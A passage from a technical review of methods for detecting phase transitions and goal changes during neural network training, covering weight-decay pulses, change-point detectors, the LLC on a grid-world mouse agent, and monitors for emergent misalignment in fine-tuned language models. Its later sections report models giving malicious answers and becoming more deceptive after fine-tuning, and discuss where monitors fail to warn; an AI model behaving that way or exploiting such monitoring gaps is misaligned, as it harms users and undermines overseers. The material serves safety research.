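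The full study covers 70 undisturbed runs on three tasks, with 23,926 starting points and 239,260 branches. All three tasks showed the same shift from erratic to ordered responses, but on two of them Lin and Wang used only runs with unusually clean learning curves. Of 1,000 parity-matching runs, 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training, and 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp rise. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of those 105. On sparse parity, they kept 24 of 508 runs, also requiring that test accuracy never fall once it began to rise. They did not filter the 16 modular addition runs this way, and the results there were especially consistent, so selection can't explain the whole pattern.

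The study doesn't test for false alarms. It measures the response to a perturbation as a shift in the time of generalization, which is undefined for a run that never generalizes. With a different measure, the study could have used the 823 parity-matching runs that fell short of 95% to check whether responses also become ordered in networks that are not about to succeed.

### When the outcome stops changing

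Lin and Wang also asked whether a pulse changed which solution a network reached or only when it got there. They took the weights of the undisturbed run and of each branch when each first reached 95% test accuracy, then computed the test-loss barrier, which is the extra loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

The barrier was often high after early pulses and fell towards zero as the pulses came later, while the ordered effect on timing remained. In parity matching, the barrier dropped at about the point where the responses became ordered, but in modular addition it was already low well before then. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. An early push can send the ball into a different valley, whereas a late one only speeds it up or slows it down.

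A late pulse also leaves a branch less time to drift away from the original run, which could lower the barrier by itself. Lin and Wang checked this in three runs by comparing pulses that started only 500 epochs apart and following the branches for several thousand epochs. The earlier pulses sent the weights in visibly different directions, while the later ones left them on nearly the same path, so the shorter time is probably not the main explanation.

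The pattern was less clear when weight decay was replaced with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the loss. More regularization again made the network generalize earlier, but the effects were ordered by regularization strength only shortly before the network generalized. The test-loss barrier was close to zero almost throughout, so it could not show when the outcome became fixed. The training-loss barrier did fall late in training.

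### Cost and prior knowledge

The two methods differ most in what a researcher can learn while training is still going on.

| | Commutator defect | Weight-decay pulses |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Training batches and the training loss | A test set and a definition of success |
| Extra computation | Four forward and backward passes per pair of batches | Many branches, each trained until it generalizes |
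| When the result is available | Immediately | After the branches have generalized |
| Runs that never generalize | The defect often rises there too | The response is undefined |

With five pairs of batches, one measurement of the defect takes 20 passes. If the batches are the usual size, measuring every 100 steps would add about 20% to the compute used for training, and every 500 steps about 4%. The 3,310 branches of the parity-matching run described above trained for an average of roughly 5,000 epochs each, which took well over a thousand times the compute of the run itself.

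A coarser scan would take much less compute, but it still couldn't give a warning. The effect of a pulse at epoch 5,000 becomes known only when the branches generalize, and anyone who can train them that far could train the original network just as far and look at it. Pulses are more useful for finding out afterwards when a run's outcome became fixed.

Developers would want to know when this happens for goals, so that they could intervene earlier. But a goal has no test set that defines success. Using the training loss for the barrier, and comparing branches after equal numbers of steps, can fail even in a simple case. The hypothetical agent has a weight r for red, a weight c for crosses and a training loss of (r + c − 1)². If one branch ended up pursuing red things and another crosses, the loss would be zero everywhere on the straight line between them, so the barrier would be zero even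 though the pulse had changed the agent's goal.

The defect has the same limitation here. If the batches differ only in their target score for a red cross, their gradients depend on r + c, not on how the total is divided between the two weights. The defect would not change if an agent drifted from red things to crosses while r + c stayed constant.

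## How many transitions each measure flags

A measure such as the LLC or the commutator defect produces a curve, so counting transitions also requires a detector, which is a rule for deciding which changes in the curve are transitions. Two detectors can give different counts for the same curve, so a count means little unless the reader knows which detector was used.

### One curve, three detectors

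Suppose an invented measure takes these values at ten checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Most people would probably see three levels here, with a jump after checkpoint 3 and a larger one after checkpoint 7.

A threshold rule might flag the first checkpoint where the value exceeds 8, which is checkpoint 8, so the count is one. Rules of this kind, including the onset rule for the commutator defect, record only the first crossing, so they can never flag more than one transition per run.

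Another detector flags zeros of the slope, where the curve switches between rising and falling. It flags four, at checkpoints 2, 5, 6 and 9.

A change-point method divides the curve into segments and adds up the squared distances between each value and its segment's average. More segments always fit at least as well, so the method also adds a penalty for each change and picks the division with the lowest total.

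| Changes | Best places to divide | Squared error | Total with a penalty of 10 | Total with a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 144.9 | 144.9 | 144.9 |
| 1 | After 7 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| 2 | After 3 and 7 | 2.3 | 22.3 | 62.3 |
| 3 | After 3, 4 and 7 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 92.0 |

With a penalty of 10 the method finds two changes, and with a penalty of 30 it finds one.

The penalty of 10 gives the answer most people would give by eye, but it isn't reliable on other curves. The same method also finds two changes in a straight line that rises from 1 to 10 over ten checkpoints. Flat segments fit a slope badly, so the method cuts the slope into steps. It can therefore report transitions in a measure that only drifts steadily.

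### Boundaries at plateaus, or transitions between them

Smoothing removes most of the zeros of the slope. If we replace each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the curve becomes 1.7, 2.7, 4.3, 5.3, 5.7, 7.3, 9.7, 11.3, which never falls. Its smallest rise is 0.3, between checkpoints 5 and 6. The rule that Hoogland and colleagues used for the LLC counts a near-plateau like this if the slope is within a set tolerance of zero. A tolerance of 0.5 would flag one plateau here, and a tolerance of 0.2 would flag none.

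Researchers who agree about the plateau can still report different numbers of transitions. Hoogland and colleagues treat plateaus as boundaries, so the smoothed curve has one boundary and two stages. Elliott and colleagues call the steep parts phase transitions, and this curve has two. Their agent's three phases are periods when its policy is fairly stable, while Hoogland's stages are usually periods when the model is changing, so "phase" and "stage" have nearly opposite meanings. If a transition is a rapid change between two stable periods, the steep parts are the ones to count.

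Some studies define training stages using a curve other than the measure being studied. Mehendale and Chopra divide the training of an MLP into four stages, placing two of the boundaries where test accuracy passes 5% and 95%. The effective rank, smoothed over five measurements, changes direction only once, beginning to fall when test accuracy reaches 95%. Counting the stages in their plot would therefore overstate the number of transitions in the rank.

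### Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

Saving only every second checkpoint of the invented run would give the values 2, 2, 6, 6 and 12, with two flat stretches instead of four zeros of the slope. Saving every third would give 2, 5, 6 and 11, with no flat stretches. Measurement noise also adds zeros. Hoogland and colleagues reduced it by using the same sequence of random noise for the LLC estimate at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother.

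They also calculated the slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. The two slopes are related by

dλ̂/d(ln t) = t · dλ̂/dt.

A slope of exactly zero is zero on both the linear and logarithmic axes, but a slope near zero on one axis may be far from zero on the other. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.0001 per step at both step 1,000 and step 100,000. On the logarithmic axis, the slopes are 0.1 and 10. With a tolerance of 1, only the slope at step 1,000 could count as part of a plateau.

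The time axis can also make a steady change look sudden. A quantity that grows with the logarithm of the step is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, a run of 100,000 steps completes three fifths of that growth in its first 1,000 steps, so it looks like a jump followed by a long plateau. A quantity that grows in proportion to the step seems to rise suddenly late in training on a logarithmic axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) therefore looked for a transition on an ordinary axis. Statistics of the correct words in the model's output, such as their variance relative to their mean, changed sharply at the same point in training. This rules out logarithmic rescaling as the cause, but the choice of statistics could still be responsible.

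### Jumps in class separability

The most direct attempt to use a count comes from Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*. The networks were ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, with 18, 50 or 101 layers. They had already learned to classify one large image collection, and Jithendrakumar trained them further on smaller ones. The measure was class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies between classes instead of within them:

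S = between-class variation / (within-class variation + between-class variation)

The detector flagged a transition whenever S in any of four parts of the network changed by more than 5% of its starting value between consecutive measurements. The averages on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small images in 10 and 100 classes, were as follows.

| Network | Transitions, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Transitions, CIFAR-100 | Test accuracy |
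|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 85.5% | 0.8 | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.7 | 79.6% | 7.8 | 49.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.7 | 74.0% | 7.8 | 46.2% |

The number of transitions correlated negatively with accuracy, strongly on CIFAR-10 (−0.84) and CIFAR-100 (−0.87) but less so on a harder dataset with 200 classes (−0.45) and on deliberately corrupted images (−0.19).

Most of this pattern comes from differences between the three networks. When Jithendrakumar compared only runs of the same architecture, the correlation was +0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. With 15 runs on CIFAR-100, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

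The counts are also close to the maximum. Training lasted 50 epochs with a measurement every five, which leaves only nine or ten intervals, so an average of 8.7 means the detector flagged almost every interval in the deepest network. By this standard, the network was changing throughout training, so the count doesn't describe rapid changes separated by stable periods.

Nobody knows how a different threshold would change the results, because Jithendrakumar didn't keep the separability curves. Jithendrakumar argues that the results are fairly robust because the rank correlation is also strong, but a new threshold can change the ranks. If one run has three changes of 6% and another has a single change of 20%, a 5% threshold gives counts of three and one, while a 10% threshold gives zero and one.

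### Hidden states in weight statistics

To detect transitions, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted hidden Markov models to 40 runs per task at once, using 14 statistics of the weights, including norms, averages and singular values. A hidden Markov model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values of these statistics, and that the run can stay in its state or switch at each checkpoint.

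They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which plays the same part as the penalty in the change-point example. It is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable values in the model, n is the amount of data and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the data. The best model has the lowest value.

For modular addition, in the setup of Nanda and colleagues, this procedure gave six states. With the weight norm as the only statistic, it gave 15. A simpler method that groups similar checkpoints and ignores their order gave 16, and Hu and colleagues note that it tended to use as many groups as they allowed. All three counts come from the same 40 runs.

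A run can also skip states, so the number of states does not determine the number of transitions. In the modular addition runs that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, one network went straight from the starting state to the state in which the loss became low, while others passed through one or two states in between, so the runs had one, two or three transitions. The runs with more transitions took longer to generalize.

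Only some of the switches match known changes. The switch into the low-loss state corresponds to generalization, but memorization happens entirely within the starting state, so no switch marks its end. The model therefore doesn't reproduce the three phases that Nanda and colleagues described.

The hidden Markov model can flag switches even when training only drifts steadily. In image classification on CIFAR-100, training was smooth, all 40 runs followed the same path, and the norms rose throughout, yet the hidden Markov model divided the path into five states with four switches. As with the straight line, each state has a fixed average, so it needs several states to follow a slow climb.

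### Changes in what a language model writes

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, applied a change detector to a model's outputs instead of its weights or activations. At each point between two checkpoints, they compared the texts the model would write at the L checkpoints before that point with the texts it would write at the L checkpoints after it.

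1. Give the model a prompt at each checkpoint and sample many short continuations.
2. For each continuation x, calculate the probability p that it came from the correct side: p = P_own(x) / (P_before(x) + P_after(x)), where P_own is the distribution on the side that produced it.
3. Average 2p − 1 over all continuations. The score is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they never produce the same text.
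4. Treat the peaks of this score as possible transitions.

If a model answers only "yes" or "no", and its probability of answering "yes" is 0.8 before a point and 0.2 after it, the score at that point is 0.36.

The method works where the right answer is obvious. When the prompt asked whether a number was larger than 42, an instruction-tuned model's score peaked clearly at 42. But a peak gives little information about its cause. In another test, models from the Pythia family showed a peak between the bare prompts "2020" and "2021", probably because their vocabulary has a single token for "2020" but needs two for "2021".

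Arnold and colleagues then followed a Pythia model through training, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. With L = 6, the outputs showed two peaks, one at the start and one at around step 80,000. With L = 1 and a few very short prompts, they showed peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. The researchers compared the checkpoints on either side of each of these peaks and found that the model behaved almost the same before and after. The peaks came from single unusual checkpoints rather than lasting changes in behaviour.

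On the same run, the distributions of weights in individual layers had peaks at the start and at around steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000. The last peak may be connected to the change in outputs at the same time, but the study doesn't establish that.

Different prompts also produced peaks at different times, so averaging over prompts can hide a change that affects only some of them. The overall loss can hide such changes too, and Barez and colleagues caution that a loss curve without a bump is no evidence that every change was gradual.

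### Several measures on the same run

Differences between studies could come from the networks instead of the measures, so comparing measures on the same run is more informative. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) did this with three measures on eight transformers learning multiplication modulo 97. The main measure, which requires class labels and held-out data, was the average squared distance between class centres divided by the average squared distance of inputs from their own class centre. The others were the weight norm and a running average of the gradient. Each measure had its own threshold, set relative to its value at step 3,000.

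| Measure | Threshold | Flagged before generalization | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class distance ratio | Rises above 2.5 times its baseline | 8 of 8 runs | 950 steps |
| Weight norm | Falls below 75% of its baseline | 0 of 8 runs | −450 steps |
| Running average of the gradient | Falls below 50% of its baseline | 3 of 8 runs | −1,860 steps |

All three measures flagged one transition per run because only the first crossing was recorded. The comparison is therefore about timing, which depends on the thresholds. A 90% threshold instead of 75% would have made the weight norm signal earlier. Even at 75%, the norm doesn't always lag behind generalization. On the rearrangements of five objects, it crossed the threshold at step 7,600, and the network didn't generalize until step 20,200.

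The following table collects the counts. An empty cell means that the study reported no number.

| Measure | System | Detector | Transitions flagged | Matched to an independently observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Small language model | Plateaus of the smoothed curve | 4 boundaries | Changes in 4 of 5 stages |
| LLC | Regression transformer | Plateaus of the smoothed curve | 4 boundaries | Changes in 4 of 5 stages |
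| Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue | Same regression transformer | Comparison with the LLC | 1 of the LLC's 4 boundaries | |
| Restricted and excluded losses | Modular addition | | 2 boundaries between three phases | |
| Critical dimension | Modular addition | | | |
| 14 weight statistics | Modular addition | Hidden Markov model, 6 states | 1 to 3 before the loss is low | 1 (generalization) |
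| Weight norm | Same modular addition runs | Hidden Markov model, 15 states | | |
| 14 weight statistics | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 4 | |
| Class separability | Three ResNets on CIFAR-10 | Change of more than 5% | 0.7, 7.7 and 8.7 on average | |
| Output distribution | Pythia | Peaks, L = 6 | 2 | 1, tentatively |
| Weight distributions by layer | Same Pythia run | Peaks, L = 6 | 5 | 1, tentatively |
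| Effective rank | MLP on modular addition | Sign of the smoothed slope | 1 | 1 (generalization) |
| Class distance ratio | Modular multiplication | First crossing | 1 | 1 (generalization) |
| Commutator defect | SCAN | First crossing | 0 or 1 | 1 in 11 of 12 runs that generalized |

Several of these studies applied more than one measure to the same training run, but none applied the same detector to a weight norm, a restricted loss, a similarity measure, the LLC and a response to perturbation, all from one run. The table therefore can't show that one measure is more sensitive than another. For example, the LLC's four boundaries and the effective rank's single turn come from different networks, tasks and detection rules.

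The last column has the fewest entries, although it matters most to anyone who plans to find transitions before interpreting them. For many of the flagged transitions, nobody has checked whether anything else changed at the same time.

### Estimating false alarms

A detector's settings can affect how often it gives false alarms as much as the choice of measure does. The two rules that Wang and colleagues applied to the probabilities of correct answers both gave false alarms in at least half of the 12 runs that did not grok. A third rule, which required the signal to exceed 20 times its baseline, gave false alarms in only three of those runs, but it detected only two of the five runs that grokked. On runs from another set of random seeds, the rule that required the signal to exceed ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows detected none of the networks that grokked. A false-alarm rate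 measured on a few seeds may therefore not hold for others.

The simplest check on a flagged transition is to train many networks that differ only in their random seed. If the transition appears at about the same point in every run, it is unlikely to be noise from a single run. But an artefact can also recur, for example if the learning rate changes at a fixed step. Runs took different paths through Hu and colleagues' states, which suggests that a transition may be real even if it appears in only some runs.

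It also helps to set the detector's threshold on some seeds and test it on others. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, did this while continuing to train a language model with 600 million parameters. The detector added up small deviations in rank statistics, such as effective rank, until their sum passed a limit. Wang damaged training in three ways, with three seeds each, and calibrated the limits for each seed on healthy runs from the other two. The detector flagged all nine damaged runs within 60 steps, but it gave an earlier warning than held-out loss in only one of them, and it raised false alarms on healthy runs it had not been calibrated on. Checking for both increases and decreases mattered, because one kind of damage raised the rank and another lowered some of the rank statistics.

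Control runs in which the change cannot happen are more informative than ordinary healthy runs. Howe built such controls for small transformers that learn induction, the copying of repeated text by induction heads. Induction depends on another head that attends to the previous word, so Howe used the formation of that head as an alarm. The alarm never went off in ten control runs whose training text contained no repetition, which left nothing for induction to learn.

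Howe then designed a language in which the previous word was useful even without induction. The alarm went off in all ten control runs with this language, although the networks could not learn induction, so it was far less specific than it had appeared in the first set of controls. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour at the same moment removed the false alarms in both languages.

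Howe also separates runs that cannot make a transition from runs that stop too soon to make one. An alarm in a run that would have generalized with more training isn't false. Seeing no alarms in ten control runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 26% would still raise none about 5% of the time. Researchers would need 59 control runs without an alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

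A control for the agent among the coloured spheres might be a run in which the other bot never appears. The agent could still learn to steer around obstacles, but it couldn't learn to follow the bot. If a detector flagged as many transitions in this run as in the original, most of those flagged in the original would probably concern skills rather than the goal.

Testing on artificial curves with known answers takes much less computing. Truong tested a procedure for dating the fall in effective rank on nine invented cases, including runs that ended before the rank had settled and runs in which it rose again. The tests revealed an error that had made an earlier version's results seem more certain than they were.

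Random-walk baselines show how much structure chance alone produces. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu compared real training with artificial paths whose steps had the same lengths but random directions. In modular arithmetic, a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variation in the weights over training, compared with about 61% for a long random walk in many dimensions. Xu made this comparison only for the direction of movement and didn't test the commutator defect this way.

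Researchers can run a similar check on any curve by shuffling the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, adding them up again and rerunning the detector. The invented curve has nine such changes, three falls and six rises. In a random order, an average of four of the eight neighbouring pairs contain a fall and a rise, and each of these pairs produces a zero of the slope. The original curve also had four zeros, so they are no evidence of stages. Shuffling can't test the two jumps this way, because it moves the changes of 3 and 5 without altering their size. To judge the jumps, researchers need control runs that show how large an ordinary change is.

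## A trial on an agent whose goal changes during training

To test whether a label-agnostic measure can reveal a change of goal, researchers need an agent whose goal changes in a way they can check. Elliott and colleagues trained one in a world so small that they could calculate the agent's behaviour in every possible situation. They compared its policy with its LLC throughout training.

### A mouse, some cheese and a favoured corner

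The world is a 13 by 13 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 11 by 11 open squares. A mouse starts on one square and a piece of cheese lies on another. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese on move T earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more. With γ = 0.98, reaching the cheese on the tenth move earns 0.83.

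A second setting, α, is the probability that the cheese appears on a random square instead of in the top-left corner. In the main experiment α was 0.6, so the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of episodes.

There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. It fell in steps, and between the steps the mouse followed one of three fairly stable policies:

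1. In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner by a short route and passes through the cheese if it can do so on the way.
3. In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese.

A mouse in phase 2 never moves down or right, so it reaches the cheese in every corner episode but in only about 29% of random placements. If training had stopped in that phase, a developer who wanted a cheese-seeking agent would have had one that mostly sought the corner.

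Training only with the cheese in the corner (α = 0) produces that kind of agent, which goes to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had found the same behavior in an earlier version of this environment. With α = 1, the corner has no special value, and the intermediate phases don't appear.

### Recognizing the phases by hand

The policy at any checkpoint is a list of 58,080 probabilities, one for each of the four moves in each situation. Elliott and colleagues wrote down which probabilities each phase requires and measured the distance from the agent's list to the nearest list that meets those requirements. If the distance was below 15% of the largest possible distance, they counted the agent as in that phase.

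For example, if a mouse moves up 60% of the time and left 40% in every situation, its distance from phase 1 is about 12% of the largest distance, so it counts as being in that phase. A mouse that always moves left is at about 58%, so it doesn't.

The cutoff affects the dates. For cutoffs between 8% and 16%, the interval between phases 2 and 3 stayed within 25% of its usual length, but the interval between phases 1 and 2 grew by up to 43%. Above 16%, the rule detected phase 2 too early. Below 5%, it detected no phases.

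Arnold and colleagues note that physicists need a few well-chosen quantities, called order parameters, to describe a phase of matter, and that choosing them takes intuition and prior knowledge of the system. Here the descriptions of the policies serve as order parameters, and three descriptions were not always enough. In a few runs the mouse passed through another phase, in which it went straight to the cheese unless the cheese lay on one particular side. Elliott and colleagues had to describe that policy separately.

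### The LLC rises with each new policy

The LLC estimator needs the reward but no description of any policy. Elliott and colleagues applied it to 25 runs that differed only in their random seed, at six checkpoints in each phase.

| Phase | Where the mouse goes | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drifts up and left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | The corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
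| 3 | The cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each change of policy, as the theory predicted. The phase averages are far apart, but a single reading can be ambiguous. If the values in each phase followed a bell curve, about 6% of phase 2 readings would be above 200 and about 7% of phase 3 readings would be below 200.

The weight norm did much worse than the LLC on the same runs. It climbed steadily from about 70 to 77, with no steps when the policy changed. This is one of the few direct comparisons of two label-agnostic measures on an agent whose goal is known to change.

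Regret dropped sharply whenever the LLC rose, so anyone watching the agent's reward would have seen both changes without estimating the LLC. Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the LLC was a linear function of regret (p ≈ 0.0001). That test doesn't rule out a curved relationship, in which the LLC would still contain no extra information. There is better evidence of extra information from late in training, when the LLC changed and regret hardly did.

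Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of compute. Each checkpoint took about five GPU-hours, whereas an entire training run took about three hours on a slightly older GPU. Estimating it for the 18 checkpoints that one run contributed to the table would have taken about 90 GPU-hours.

### Settings in which the middle phase disappears

Elliott and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 for these estimates because the largest share of runs made both transitions with those values. They detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. They also trained 14 or 15 agents in each of 12 settings, combining four values of α with three of γ.

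| α | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Middle phase appears | Middle phase usually appears | Always skipped |
| 0.7 | Middle phase appears | Sometimes skipped | Always skipped |

When the mouse skipped phase 2, it went straight from drifting up and left to seeking the cheese. This is plausible because, with γ close to 1, taking longer to reach the corner reduces the discounted reward only slightly, so the mouse gains less from the short routes of phase 2. With a high α, the cheese is also often away from the corner, so the mouse gains more from learning to go to the cheese.

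Agents can therefore end up with the same goal after either one transition or two. A developer who saw the corner-seeking phase in earlier runs could not count on seeing it again after slightly changing the discount factor.

### Before the policy changed, or with it

Elliott and colleagues report that the LLC rises at the transitions, but they give no lead time. Their theory predicts a rise during a transition, so it doesn't predict a lead either. The averages in the table can't show whether the LLC rose first, because they come from checkpoints inside the phases. Any claim of a short lead would also have to account for the dates shifting with the cutoff. On this evidence the LLC moved with the policy, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition of a progress measure, which requires the measure to move first.

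The theory alone can't predict when the agent's policy will change. According to the free energy formula, a more complex policy should replace a simpler one once n/ln n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret, where n is the number of episodes seen. Between phases 2 and 3, the LLC differs by about 203. The phase 2 mouse misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, which lowers its average reward by roughly 0.37. The switch should therefore come after about 4,600 episodes. Each weight update used data from 9,600 copies of the grid, so the mouse should have sought the cheese almost at once. Instead, it took hundreds of updates just to reach phase 2.

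This calculation takes the theory and the estimated LLCs more literally than Elliott and colleagues do, but it shows that the theory predicts the order in which the policies appear and not when each one appears.

A simple formula fitted to finished runs did much better at dating the first transition. The number of updates the mouse needed to get from phase 1 to phase 2 was close to

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ),

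with an error of at most 9%. For the main setting this gives about 990 updates. The formula uses nothing from inside the network. It does need completed runs of the same kind, and the researchers fitted it to the runs it describes instead of testing it on new ones.

### Complexity without content

The two jumps in the LLC correspond to different changes. Between phases 1 and 2, the mouse's usual destination stays the same. The main changes are that the mouse stops wasting moves against the walls and learns to turn towards cheese in its own row or column. In about three quarters of all positions, an even mix of up and left already satisfies the description of phase 2. Between phases 2 and 3, the destination changes. The LLC curve does not show that the first jump is mostly a gain in skill and the second a change of goal.

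Even the second jump is open to another reading. As with the tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues, one could say that the phase 2 mouse already had the right goal but hadn't yet learned to go down or right. The descriptions of the phases list only moves, which fit both readings.

A change between equally complex goals might not show up in the LLC. If researchers retrained a corner-seeking mouse to prefer the bottom-right corner, the LLC should end up close to its earlier value because the grid is symmetrical. The LLC might change during the switch, but nobody has reported this experiment.

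The LLC can also change while the goal stays the same. In every run it fell gradually late in phase 3, although the mouse kept taking short routes to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. That simplification may be worth knowing about, but a detector that looks for flat points in the curve could flag the peak before the fall as a boundary between stages.

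An agent trained only with corner cheese poses a more basic problem. It never acquires the intended goal, so there is no later switch for any measure to detect. A curve with no sign of a switch could mean that the agent formed either a good goal or a bad one early in training.

The most encouraging result came when Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the mice of phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. The LLC still often spiked, or its slope changed abruptly, when the mouse switched from one phase to the other. So the estimate sometimes responded to a change of goal even on episodes where both goals lead to equally good behaviour, which is the situation that makes goals hard to test.

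The researchers don't say how often a spike accompanied the switch or how often one appeared at other times, and both counts are needed before anyone relies on the result. The corner-only estimates also varied much more, both within and between runs. The network was changing a great deal at the time of the switch, so the spike may reflect general changes in the weights.

### Language models that turn malicious during fine-tuning

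Language models offer a less clear-cut test. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a smaller dataset) on insecure code sometimes led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. It is unclear whether such a model has acquired a new goal or begun to imitate a nastier character, but its behaviour changes far beyond the training task.

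Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and learns a small addition to them, the product BA of two thin matrices. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so researchers can follow one learned direction through training.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues did this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe that work, it found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a spike in the gradient norm (the size of the update that training calls for) and a sudden rotation of the learned direction. The measure of rotation compares the path before and after a step t:

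c_t = cosine of the angle between (v_(t−5) − v_t) and (v_(t+5) − v_t),

where v_t is the learned vector at step t. On a straight path c_t is −1, at a right-angled turn it is 0, and if training doubles back it is +1. Neither signal requires anyone to name a trait. The rotation is known only five steps late, because the formula uses v_(t+5).

Rao and colleagues looked for the same signals in a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment. The gradient norm jumped when they switched datasets and spiked near step 200, but they consider that spike spurious and saw no other clear one. The learned direction also turned sharply near step 200 in the first stage, but they found no match between that turn and the misalignment scores. In the later stages, the direction swung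 back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

This is a serious failure to replicate, but it isn't decisive, because the rotation comes from a rank-1 adapter, while the scores that Rao and colleagues cite beside it appear to come from a rank-32 one. Their behavioural results also depended on answer length. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

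### When the behaviour changed

Measuring a lead time requires dating the change in behaviour, and findings differ on how sudden that change is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned under both random seeds. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared.

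The last checkpoint at which the difference from the secure copy was not statistically significant ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For one model, it was step 12 with one seed and step 24 with the other. The researchers collected 720 answers per model and might have detected the change earlier with more.

Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the behavioural change into parts. Misalignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and came last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A measure that reacts to any change in output would therefore respond before the misalignment appeared, but mostly to a new writing style.

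*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a smoother pattern. In most of the experiments, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. None of the learning-rate schedules tested produced a model that learned the task equally well and stayed much better aligned.

The two findings may be compatible. Suppose misalignment rises by five percentage points each time the loss halves. A fall in the loss from 0.1 to 0.05 then adds as much misalignment as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, but is hardly visible on a plot of the loss. Much of the misalignment would appear after the task looked finished, even though its relationship to the loss was smooth.

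Converting logits to probabilities can also make a steady change look abrupt. If one answer's logit lead over another rises evenly from −6 to 6 in 12 steps, the middle four steps account for about three quarters of the change in its probability. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the sharp jumps in a small model's token probabilities to this kind of smooth crossing and finds no underlying phase transition.

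The agent's goal may not change at a single point in training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found changes in several behaviours, of which deception rose most consistently. The answers also became less coherent in every model. A lead time measured against one overall misalignment rate could be quite different from one measured against deception alone.

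### What naming the trait adds

The most direct test of timing comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They named seven traits in advance: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

1. For each trait, give the original model system prompts that express it and others that contradict it. The difference between the average activations is the trait's direction.
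2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each of the seven directions.
3. Convert the seven numbers into a predicted misalignment rate, using a formula fitted to earlier runs whose behaviour the researchers had already scored.
4. Raise an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%.

The monitor was tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three new datasets. Twenty-four runs became misaligned. The alarm came before the measured rate passed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps.

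The design partly explains the lack of warning. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the formula to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so even a perfect monitor would cross 6% exactly when the rate itself did. A formula fitted to the rate 20 steps later might give earlier warning from the same activations. The five false alarms are slight evidence for this, because they all came in runs that later became misaligned.

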